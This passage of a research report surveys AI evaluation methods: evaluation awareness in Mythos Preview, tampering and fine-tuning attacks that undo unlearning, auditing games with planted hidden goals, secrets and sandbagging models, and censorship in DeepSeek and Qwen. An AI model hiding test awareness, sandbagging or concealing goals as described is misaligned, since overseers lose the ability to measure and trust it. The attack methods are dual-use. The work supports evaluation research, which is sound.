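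Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 7.6% of turns, mostly unverbalised, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. Apollo Research gives the split of the 7.6% as 6.5% unverbalised and 0.8% verbalised. The remaining 0.3% may be turns in which both the text and the activations showed awareness. On these figures, a tester who read the whole chain of thought would still have missed most of the cases.

However, the 6.5% depends heavily on the verbaliser. A request to buy uranium on the darknet looks like a test to any reader, so the verbaliser may have inferred a test from the scene even if the model did not. Anthropic ran a control on 465 transcripts from its own staff's coding sessions. The verbaliser found unverbalised awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns, so it does not flag every transcript as a test. But coding sessions are much less dramatic than the audits, and Anthropic concedes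 that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. Anthropic also built a probe from contrasting prompts, much as Nguyen and colleagues did, and found it "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser. The best evidence is the handful of transcripts that both methods flagged. They make it likely that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it, but they don't establish how often.

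Anthropic then used steering to test whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour. In an early version of Mythos Preview, it weakened three directions derived from texts about recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception increased slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with its test awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

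That is fairly reassuring about Mythos Preview, but the main effect has another possible explanation. A model that is less suspicious of being tested may be less suspicious in general, including of the user. Suppressing suspicion could make it more helpful to a criminal whether or not it suspects a test. The random directions don't rule this out, because they only control for the effect of steering itself.

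Anthropic also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in that model's successor, Mythos 5, and says in the system card that the model doesn't always verbalise it. The Mythos results required reading and editing a closed model's activations, which no outsider could have done through the public service. Apollo Research, which has an interest in the matter because it is an external evaluator, argues that such evaluators should get the same kinds of access as a developer's own testers, including a version of the model with the steering built in.

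### Searching for failures with gradients

Nobody can try every prompt, because Kimi K3's vocabulary allows roughly $10^{104}$ different strings of just 20 tokens. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out in a footnote that such strings vastly outnumber the particles in the known universe.

Gradients help a tester choose which changes to a prompt to try. If the tester wants the reply to the lock-picking question to open with "Sure", they can use gradients to estimate how different changes at each position in the prompt would affect the probability of that word. The tester's software tries the most promising changes, keeps those that help and repeats the process. It has to try them because the estimates are accurate only for tiny changes, and replacing one word with another is a large change. A tester without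 gradients can still search automatically, for example by having another language model keep rewriting the prompt, but learns only how well each complete attempt did.

Like black-box tests, the gradient-based search can prove that the model fails on some input but not that it never fails. Gradients only make a tester more likely to find a failure that exists.

Some attacks succeed without showing anything about what the model knows. If a tester uses multiple-choice questions to check whether a model has dangerous biological knowledge, a search can easily find a string that pushes the model towards the letter of the right answer. Che and colleagues avoided this by requiring each attack to work across all questions, so that it could not encode the answer to any one of them.

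A tester with the weights can also alter the embeddings or later activations directly instead of searching for text. This makes the search easier because the changes can be arbitrarily small. No user could type the result, so a successful attack doesn't prove that any real prompt would cause the same failure. But when Che and colleagues applied such attacks to 65 models, the models that failed under them also tended to fail under attacks that used prompts, which makes the method useful as an early warning.

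### Fine-tuning to bring out a hidden capability

A model can have a capability and not show it, perhaps because its developer trained it to refuse or because it underperforms on purpose. Prompting may never reveal it. A tester with the weights can train the model briefly on examples of the task done properly, or on other relevant text, and then repeat the test. If the score rises sharply, the original result understated what the model could do.

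A tester can sometimes fine-tune a model without having a copy of it. Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers jailbroke GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on just ten examples through OpenAI's API. But customers of such a service can use only the data and training methods that the operator allows.

The training may have taught the model the skill instead of revealing it. One way to study this is with a password-locked model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, 2024). Since the experimenter knows how well the unlocked model performs, they can check how much of the hidden skill, if any, a method recovers without the password.

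The main experiment of Che and colleagues also has a known upper limit, which is the original model's score. They started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which answered 70% of the questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that could help with weapons. They then trained copies to "unlearn" this knowledge with eight published methods, saving eight versions during training with each method. A model released by other researchers brought the total to 65. Judged by prompts alone, most of the methods worked well. The best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and most of these versions kept most of their general ability.

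The researchers attacked each model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and two of those used gradients. The other six tampered with the activations or weights, four of them by fine-tuning or similar changes to the weights. Here are the results for four of the eight unlearning methods, along with each model's score on a test of conversation quality:

| Unlearning method | Score before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation quality (out of 1) |
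|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Random Misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

The best prompt attack added between 1 and 14 percentage points across all eight methods, while the best tampering attack added between 31 and 47 points for seven of them. The eighth, Tamper Attack Resistance, withstood tampering, but the model it produced could hardly hold a conversation.

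Several results together are good evidence that most of the biology knowledge was still in the weights before the fine-tuning. The stronger versions of the fine-tuning used biology papers, which could have taught the model some biology, but they used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, which is very fast for learning a subject from scratch. The recovered scores also never rose more than a point above the original 70%, and there would be no particular reason for them to stop there if the training had been adding new knowledge. Che and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on general Wikipedia text, which contains little about bioweapons, and the models vulnerable to this tended to be the ones vulnerable to prompts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026)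 cites other work in which ten unrelated examples were enough to undo leading unlearning methods.

Tse and colleagues report that when developers filter hazardous material out of the training data from the start, the resulting models resist adversarial fine-tuning far better than models patched afterwards. A tester who suspects a hidden skill can therefore measure how much training it takes before the skill appears. If it takes only a few steps, that suggests the skill was already in the weights, whereas after long training the model was probably taught it. There is no sharp line between the two cases, and a capable model with broad general training will learn a related skill quickly even if it didn't have it before.

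Fine-tuning can also damage a model, in which case a low score afterwards means very little. A model that complies with every request but has lost its knowledge of chemistry is no more dangerous than before. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for comparing tampering attacks and defences, therefore measures both whether the altered model complies with harmful requests and how well it performs on ordinary problems.

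Fine-tuning results are also relevant to models that outsiders will only ever use through an API. For 64 of the 65 models in the unlearning experiment, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. To test whether this would hold for attacks the researchers had not thought of, AISI staff on the team ran a private attack that most of their co-authors could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. A developer could therefore fine-tune its own closed model to get a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might bring out.

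All 65 models came from one 8-billion-parameter model, so the numbers may not hold for larger ones. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* tests Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. It compares each model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards, and the difference grew with model size. Tests that leave the safeguards in place therefore understate the danger most for the biggest models, which are also the hardest for an outsider to fine-tune because they need the most memory.

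### Testing the worst case before a release

For a developer about to publish weights, it hardly matters whether fine-tuning reveals a skill or teaches it, because a criminal can teach the model too. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took this view in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, when OpenAI was preparing to release its gpt-oss models. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, which they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it to solve "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the results with those of other open-weight and closed models.

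Outside reviewers checked the plan for OpenAI. One of them, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine. METR rated six of its recommendations as highly urgent and believes that OpenAI at least partly addressed each of them. One was for more checks on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols. Scores had exceeded the baselines on the three other biology tests, so the ProtocolQA result could have decided whether the model counted as highly capable under OpenAI's rules. Outside reviewers can therefore improve a worst-case test without access to the weights, but they depend on the developer to run it and report it accurately.

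Tests of this kind have been rare. Che and colleagues note that Meta did not mention tampering attacks in its published accounts of safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3, although anyone could fine-tune those models after release. In May 2026 the research organisation RAND published *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a systematic review by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues of how open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 were evaluated. They argue that most existing practices suit closed models, and they propose an approach designed for open weights. Of the 37 model families they reviewed, only one met all four of the practices they checked for, and most met none.

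This measures how developers test, not how dangerous their models are, and a small model well behind the frontier may not need the full set of tests. It also holds developers to a standard that RAND had just proposed. Stephen Casper, a co-author of that proposal, also worked on the experiments with unlearned models and on the 2024 paper against relying on black-box audits, so the case for tampering tests rests to a considerable extent on one circle of researchers. Still, one in 37 is so low that the count would probably remain low under a more lenient standard.

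At least one developer of large open-weight models has since endorsed the idea. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework jointly for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. They say developers should treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before releasing weights, and that auditors need full access to the weights and internal states.

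Once the weights are public, outsiders can run tests that the developer skipped, but they are unlikely to test every model that needs it. Besides the original releases, Hugging Face and similar sites host many modified versions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies the computing power needed for fine-tuning and other tampering as a particular obstacle to testing so many models.

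## How much more have testers found by having the weights?

Researchers can measure what the weights add to a test only if they know in advance what there is to find. They therefore train a trait into a model, train the model to hide it, and give the model to investigators who don't know what the trait is. If investigators with more access identify the trait more often, the extra access probably helped.

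In an early exercise of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a reward-hacking objective, so that it aimed for whatever its training had scored highly, whether or not users wanted it. Three of four human teams detected the objective. Four teams are too few to compare kinds of access, and people can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Later experiments have used software investigators, which can start afresh any number of times.

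### Planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include constant flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and exclusively positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The team taught each behaviour to some versions with chat transcripts that demonstrate it and to others with invented documents that describe it. They then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method only trained the model on replies with the confession edited out, while the stronger one also penalised the original confessions.

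The investigator was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, which is roughly what most APIs allow. In 12 of the 13 set-ups, it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it named ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted one. The researchers ran each set-up 16 times on every model, or 896 runs per set-up. These runs cover only 14 behaviours, so the success rates are less certain than one would expect from 896 runs.

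With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Of the five tools that used the model's internals, two steered the model and three turned its activations into something readable, such as a list of labelled features or a description in words. On models given the weaker training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the models had been taught with documents, but left it at about 34% if they had been taught with transcripts. On models given the stronger training, the success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with these tools than without them. Steering towards honesty did the most harm, with a success rate of 22.3% across all models. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

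The three best tools relied on control over the exact text that goes into the model, not on its internals. A chat service wraps every message in markers that show whether it comes from the system, the user or the model. A tester who controls the raw text can leave the markers out and have the model continue a plain document (text completion), write the first words of the model's reply (prefilling), or have the model write the user's next message (user sampling). In the successful set-ups, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time for the technique being used. The agent then succeeded in 58.0% of runs with text completion, 53.2% with user sampling and 51.6% with prefilling.

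User sampling worked particularly well on the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the model had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training had included many such users. The agent then checked how the model treated people from other companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

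Internals did help to reveal one model's scepticism of AI regulation. Chat alone revealed it in one of 16 runs, compared with eight using the list of labelled features and 14 using the descriptions in words. But text completion and prefilling, neither of which uses internals, each revealed it in 15.

Internals may be more useful for finding hidden behaviour than these results suggest. Without the second model's prompts, the three text techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat, so most of their gain came from those prompts. The agent could give the second model a hint about what it suspected, whereas the tools that read activations returned a fixed set of results from 50 generic prompts. A better investigator, or better software around the white-box tools, might narrow the difference. Text completion also had an advantage on the models taught with documents, where it succeeded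 more than 80% of the time, because continuing a document is close to what those models were trained to do.

No tool helped much on the hardest models, which had learned from transcripts and then received the stronger training against confession. The best tool beat plain chat by only 2.1 points on these models.

### Planted secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared black-box and white-box techniques on three kinds of secret. They trained some versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and others to answer as if they knew the user's gender while denying that they did. For the third kind, they trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow instructions hidden in the prompt in a simple encoding without revealing their content.

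In each trial, a smaller language model received one reply and whatever one technique had extracted, then guessed the secret. It had one guess for the word or the gender and five for the hidden instruction. Each test set contained 1,000 replies for the word and gender models and 1,600 for the instruction model.

When the prompt asked for the secret directly, the models usually refused. When the researchers wrote the start of the reply themselves, with words such as "My secret is:", or had the model write the user's side, the guesser succeeded more than 90% of the time on the hidden instruction and the user's gender. (Random guessing would get the gender right half the time.) White-box techniques also improved the guesses on these two secrets, but by less. When a model refuses a question, its activations may contain little information about the secret.

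Nearly every technique failed to extract the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that one English word. Prefilling worked noticeably better when testers also asked for the word in another language.

An earlier draft of the paper reported stronger white-box results for the secret word. The researchers had trained the word and gender models on a few hundred examples, nearly all connected to the secret, so the models' activations leaned towards the secret in general and reading it off was unrealistically easy. When they retrained the models with at least ten times as much unrelated chat mixed in, the white-box techniques lost that advantage. Anyone reading about a white-box success on a planted trait should therefore check how the researchers planted it.

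### Planted underperformance

In the experiments so far, the trait affected what the models wrote, so a good enough prompt could often expose it. A model that deliberately fails tests can be much harder to catch this way, since its wrong answers may look exactly like a weaker model's mistakes. The UK's AISI studied this problem with researchers from Anthropic and FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were underperforming on purpose.

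| Model | Made from | What the red team did |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama 3.3 70B | Trained it to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on most tasks unless a password was present |
| Oak | Llama 3.3 70B | Trained it to underperform only on hacking exercises, and to overuse double negatives |
| Baobab | Devstral Small | Harmless, but overuses double negatives |
| Maple | Mistral Large | Harmless, but sometimes switches language while reasoning |
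| Yew | Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless, with extra layers that do nothing, so that it looks like a larger model |

The blue team of three or four people had the weights throughout. In the first phase, they spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running probes for deception, but the rules didn't let them train the models or use gradients. They classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and wrote that Cedar, one of the other two, was the only one fit to deploy. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about one time in five.

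In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. They trained a model on a single correct solution to a task and measured how much its score on that task rose. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also concluded that Maple was not sandbagging. They had correctly flagged Oak in the first phase, but lost confidence in that answer after running out of time to train it on the hacking exercises, the only task where it underperformed. They finished with two correct answers out of five.

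The score understates how well the method worked. After the red team revealed the answers, the researchers trained Oak on one hacking solution, and its score on the hacking exercises rose by about 35 points. With another few days, the blue team would probably have caught Oak. But the password showed that Oak had been hiding only 13 points, so a tester who attributed the whole rise to sandbagging would have greatly overestimated it. Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained ten points on hard science questions, and most of the models became nearly unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always plays the same way and a model can win by copying one winning game. Training on one example is therefore better at bringing out a hidden ability than at showing that a model was deliberately hiding it.

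In the first phase, the probes correctly flagged Cedar, whose deception scores were clearly raised on many tasks. No other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the red team had added the double negatives partly because it expected them to set off deception probes, and they did, in both Baobab and Oak. The blue team couldn't tell these false alarms from real ones, so it didn't trust the probes and got little use from its access to the activations. It relied instead on transcripts and prompting, which misled it.

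In a practice game with more crudely made models, the blue team had identified one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, become moderately suspicious of the other by prompting it, and raised no false alarms. The weights mattered more once the red team trained its models to copy a real weaker model. This is good evidence that black-box methods can fail when sandbagging is well disguised. But there were only ten models in total and one blue team, so the results give little indication of how often these methods would fail.

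### How natural are these traits?

Testing on a planted trait can make a technique look better than it is. As Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, and this may make white-box work easier than it would be on a trait that developed gradually in ordinary training. Prompting can also look unrealistically effective, because some planted behaviours, such as constant flattery, show up in almost any conversation.

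The red team trained Cedar directly to sandbag, so the model never had to reason about whether to fail a test. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that does reason about this might be easier to catch, because a tester could read the plan in its chain of thought. It might also be harder to catch if it adapted to attempts to draw out its ability. They also warn that fine-tuning may bring out hidden abilities more easily in password-locked models than in real sandbaggers.

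In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI uses a model with a planted goal to argue for white-box methods. It trained the model to include the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question and to deny having any hidden goal. The model denied the goal even under aggressive questioning and confessed only when given a password. FAR.AI argues that if a model always denies a secret goal, its outputs may contain no evidence for a black-box monitor to find. In this example, though, every physics answer contains the evidence, and a tester could find it by counting words. The argument is much stronger for a model like Cedar, whose transcripts looked innocent even to people searching them for signs of sabotage.

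Some widely used models conceal information without any researcher having planted the concealment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Cywiński, 2026) studied open-weight models that Chinese developers had trained to censor political topics. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge.

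Three techniques most reliably made the answers more truthful: leaving out the chat markers, putting a few example answers in the prompt, and fine-tuning on general examples of honesty. An ordinary API customer can count on being able to use only the example answers. Asking the censored model to judge its own replies worked well for detecting false answers, and came close to the best result achievable with an uncensored model. Probes were an alternative that took less computation. The strongest techniques for getting truthful answers also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

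This agrees fairly well with the planted experiments. Control over the raw text was again valuable, and reading activations was useful but not essential. However, censorship is only one kind of concealment, and the truth is easier to get from a model that sometimes states it anyway than from one trained specifically to resist questioning.

### Censorship in DeepSeek's weights and in its service

Testers can see how much of the censorship a hosted service adds by asking its chatbot and a local copy of the model the same political questions. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek-R1, reports that official web chatbots censored many prompts that the corresponding local models answered. The difference was most noticeable for QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, which censored very little locally and much more on its official website.

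The comparison does not show how the extra layer works. The mechanism remains hidden from outsiders even though the weights are public.

R1 itself also censors when it runs locally, and several findings indicate that at least part of this censorship is in its weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, notes that the censorship carries over to distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate R1. A filter on DeepSeek's servers could not transfer with the weights to another model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which an independent group identified and removed the parameters most associated with censorship. The edited model answered political questions without refusing and kept most of its benchmark performance.

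R1's chain of thought shows another form of suppression. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) counted relevant keywords in R1's reasoning and final answers for the 99 topics with the most censored articles in its dataset. For nearly all of these topics, the reasoning contained considerably more keywords than the answers. A tester can therefore see when the model brings up a subject in its reasoning and then leaves it out of its answer. This requires neither activations nor a local copy, as long as the service returns the reasoning in full.

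The two hosted routes can also differ from each other. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences in moderation between APIs and websites that supposedly offer the same model. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) treats DeepSeek as an exception, because informal checks suggested that its API reproduced what its chatbot users saw. Those checks compared two of DeepSeek's own services, using its V3 model, so they don't conflict with the difference between local and hosted models reported in *R1dacted*.

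A remote tester can sometimes recognise a filter by the errors it returns. In the Taiwan study, some sensitive prompts to Qwen3 Max returned a technical error code, which suggests that something blocked them before they reached the model. A filter that replied with a polite refusal would have been much harder to spot. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* used only cloud APIs and acknowledges that it may not fully separate censorship in the weights from censorship in the service.

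Results also depend on the language of the prompt. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when prompted in Chinese and 7% when prompted in English. A tester who questioned the local copy in English and the website in Chinese could easily mistake the effect of language for a difference between the weights and the service.

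### How far behind is DeepSeek V4 Pro?

Government testers have mostly used local copies for the simpler purpose of measuring how capable a model is. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures put it roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had been out for about two months.

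CAISI's estimate comes from a statistical model originally developed for school exams. It gives every AI model an ability $\theta_i$ and every task a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, these scores imply that Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

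The overall score conceals large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | Yes | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | Yes | 32% | 46% |
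| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | No | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Seen by few outsiders | 46% | 63% |

V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6 on the first three benchmarks but falls well behind on the last three, none of which appear in DeepSeek's report. The choice of benchmarks therefore explains most of the gap between the eight-month and two-month figures. CAISI committed to its set in advance, so it didn't pick them to make V4 Pro look bad.

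The model may have done worse on those tests because DeepSeek had prepared it for well-known public benchmarks, either on purpose or by accidentally including the questions in its training data. V4 Pro may also, or instead, be weaker at abstract puzzles and long practical tasks. Its low score on the hacking exercises favours this second explanation, at least in part, because those tasks are public and CAISI had no advantage from secrecy there.

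CAISI didn't need the weights to discover any of this. It gave the same tests to OpenAI's models through an API and could have done so with DeepSeek's. But every PortBench task would then have passed through DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek could have kept the tasks and trained later models on them, which would have made the benchmark much less useful. Using a local copy avoided this and also ruled out silent updates and outside filters. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check for faults in its own set-up. These precautions make the eight-month figure more trustworthy, but there is no sign that the figure resulted from them.

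AISI's estimate was smaller and came from a narrower set of tests. On 70 short hacking tasks, V4 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. But on a simulated attack against a company network, which requires many correct steps in a row, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was already behind the leaders in hacking. The two institutes tested the same published model, and their estimates differed mainly because they gave it different tasks.

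### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests, it scored well below Opus 4.8 on both the unpublished PortBench (42% against 61%) and the public SWE-Bench Verified (75% against 87%). Overall, CAISI placed it level with GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier.

CAISI and AISI agreed closely on GLM-5.2's hacking ability. CAISI found it similar to that of Opus 4.6, a model four months older, and AISI found the same on its short tasks. In AISI's simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers that result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

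GLM-5.2 refused most questions with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused during ten long tasks that involved building working attacks on a browser component. CAISI's copy had no added filters, so both behaviors came from the model itself.

Neither institute used the weights to get the best possible performance from these models. CAISI left the trained refusals in place, and AISI made no special effort to optimise performance, which it says probably led to a slight underestimate of what the models can do. Just leaving out a custom prompt from Z.ai lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5–10% in CAISI's tests. Fine-tuning might have improved performance further, as it did with Cedar, though GLM-5.2 may have no hidden capabilities. The true gap between open and closed models could therefore be smaller than the published estimates.

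Kimi K3 is a useful comparison because UK AISI and CAISI tested it before its weights were available. The way the model was hosted limited them to a few cyber tests, but they still learned a good deal. They report that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into an attack, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious stage is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. K3 did not reach it in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average.

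In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The result is limited because the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Still, the institutes had established only a week after launch, before anyone could download the model, that it was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model they had tested and clearly behind the leaders. Waiting for the weights would have allowed a broader test, but its results would have been published after the release.

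### What each finding required

The table below gives the least access each finding required, which was often less than the testers had. "Internals" means reading or changing activations or weights. "Control of the serving" means deciding exactly what text enters the model and which filters surround it. Testers with a local copy always have that control, but remote testers have it only if the operator agrees. "Neither" means that ordinary prompts and replies would have been enough.

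| Finding | Least access needed |
|---|---|
| One-example training exposes Cedar's hidden ability (Taylor and colleagues) | Internals |
| Probes give raised deception scores for Cedar on many tasks (Taylor and colleagues) | Internals |
| Removing certain parameters from R1 ends its refusals on political questions (*Six misconceptions about large language models*) | Internals |
| Text completion with generated prompts raises the detection of planted behaviours from 35.5% to 58.0% (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Control of the serving |
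| Prefilling reveals two of three kinds of planted secret more than 90% of the time (Cywiński and colleagues) | Control of the serving |
| Official chatbots censor prompts that the local models answer (*R1dacted*) | Control of the serving |
| GLM-5.2 builds attacks without refusing when no filter is present (CAISI) | Control of the serving |
| Censored Qwen3 models can identify their own false answers (Cywiński) | Neither |
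| DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI) | Neither, though a local copy keeps the test questions secret |
| Kimi K3 is better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leaders (UK AISI and CAISI) | Neither |

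## Does a local copy behave like the service people use?

A local copy can score close to the developer's service on capability tests if the tester runs it the way the developer does. It is a poorer guide to how the service handles dangerous requests, because the operator's filters and monitoring don't come with the weights. Hosting companies have got very different capability scores from the same open weights, and a tester who sets up a private server can make the same mistakes.

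### From downloaded files to a working model

The tester needs serving software to load the weights, prepare each prompt and return the reply. The software puts the lock-picking question into the model's chat template, which adds some fixed text and the markers for system, user and model. If the software applies the template wrongly, the model may behave quite differently, as the experiments on planted behaviours showed.

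Even a correct template can give the model a different prompt from one day to the next. The template for Meta's Llama 3.2, for example, writes a date into the system prompt. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared replies from different GPUs, the processors that run these models. When their tests ran over more than one day, they measured a divergence of up to 37.6% from the date alone.

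Sampling settings can affect safety results too. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, Moonshot got its published scores at a temperature of 1, with a "top-p" of 0.95 on single-step tasks and 1 on agent tasks. Top-p limits the choice of the next token to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least that value. In the lock-picking example, "Sorry" (86.7%) and "Locks" (11.7%) together exceed 95%, so the model can never open with "Sure" at a top-p of 0.95. At a top-p of 1, it opens with "Sure" 1.6% of the time.

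The tester also decides how much text the model can take in at once. Kimi K3 accepts about a million tokens, but a tester whose machine is short of memory may set a lower limit, and a long task can then fail by exceeding it. A lower limit doesn't necessarily hurt performance if the software condenses the history before it reaches the limit. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Kimi K3 scored 91.2 when the software condensed the history at 300,000 tokens and 90.4 with the full limit of about a million.

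In agent tasks, the software has to find each tool call in the model's output, run the requested search or code, and return the results. If the software is set up for another model's format, it doesn't run the call, and the transcript may look as if the model gave up.

Kimi K3 keeps no memory between requests, so the tester's software must resend the whole conversation each time. This must include the model's reasoning and tool calls as well as its visible answers, because Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with its earlier reasoning in view. In an example on the Hugging Face page, a user asks for three random numbers. The model lists five in its reasoning (473, 921, 235, 215 and 222) and replies with the first three. The user then asks for the other two. If the software has dropped the reasoning, the model has no record of 215 and 222 and can only make something up. In a long programming task,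 it would lose its earlier plans in the same way, and the tester could easily mistake the result for poor ability.

A bare copy also lacks the tools that a commercial product may include. Kimi K3 scored 43.5 without tools and 56.0 with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. On DeepSWE, a programming test, changing the agent software made much less difference. Kimi K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own software and 67.3 with a simpler alternative.

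### Why the same prompt can get different replies

Even if the tester gets all of this right and sets the temperature to zero, sending the same prompt twice often produces different replies. The model always picks the token with the highest logit at this setting, but rounding can change which token that is.

These models usually run on numbers with very few significant digits. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps the equivalent of two or three decimal digits. Rounding can therefore make a total depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1008 to 1010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) has a more extreme example, in which eight numbers that should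 add up to zero gave 102 different totals when added in different orders.

A model computes each activation by adding up a long list of products, and the order of those additions depends on how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches for efficiency. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split a single sum among several cores and combine their subtotals. The same prompt's products are then added in a different order, which slightly changes its logits.

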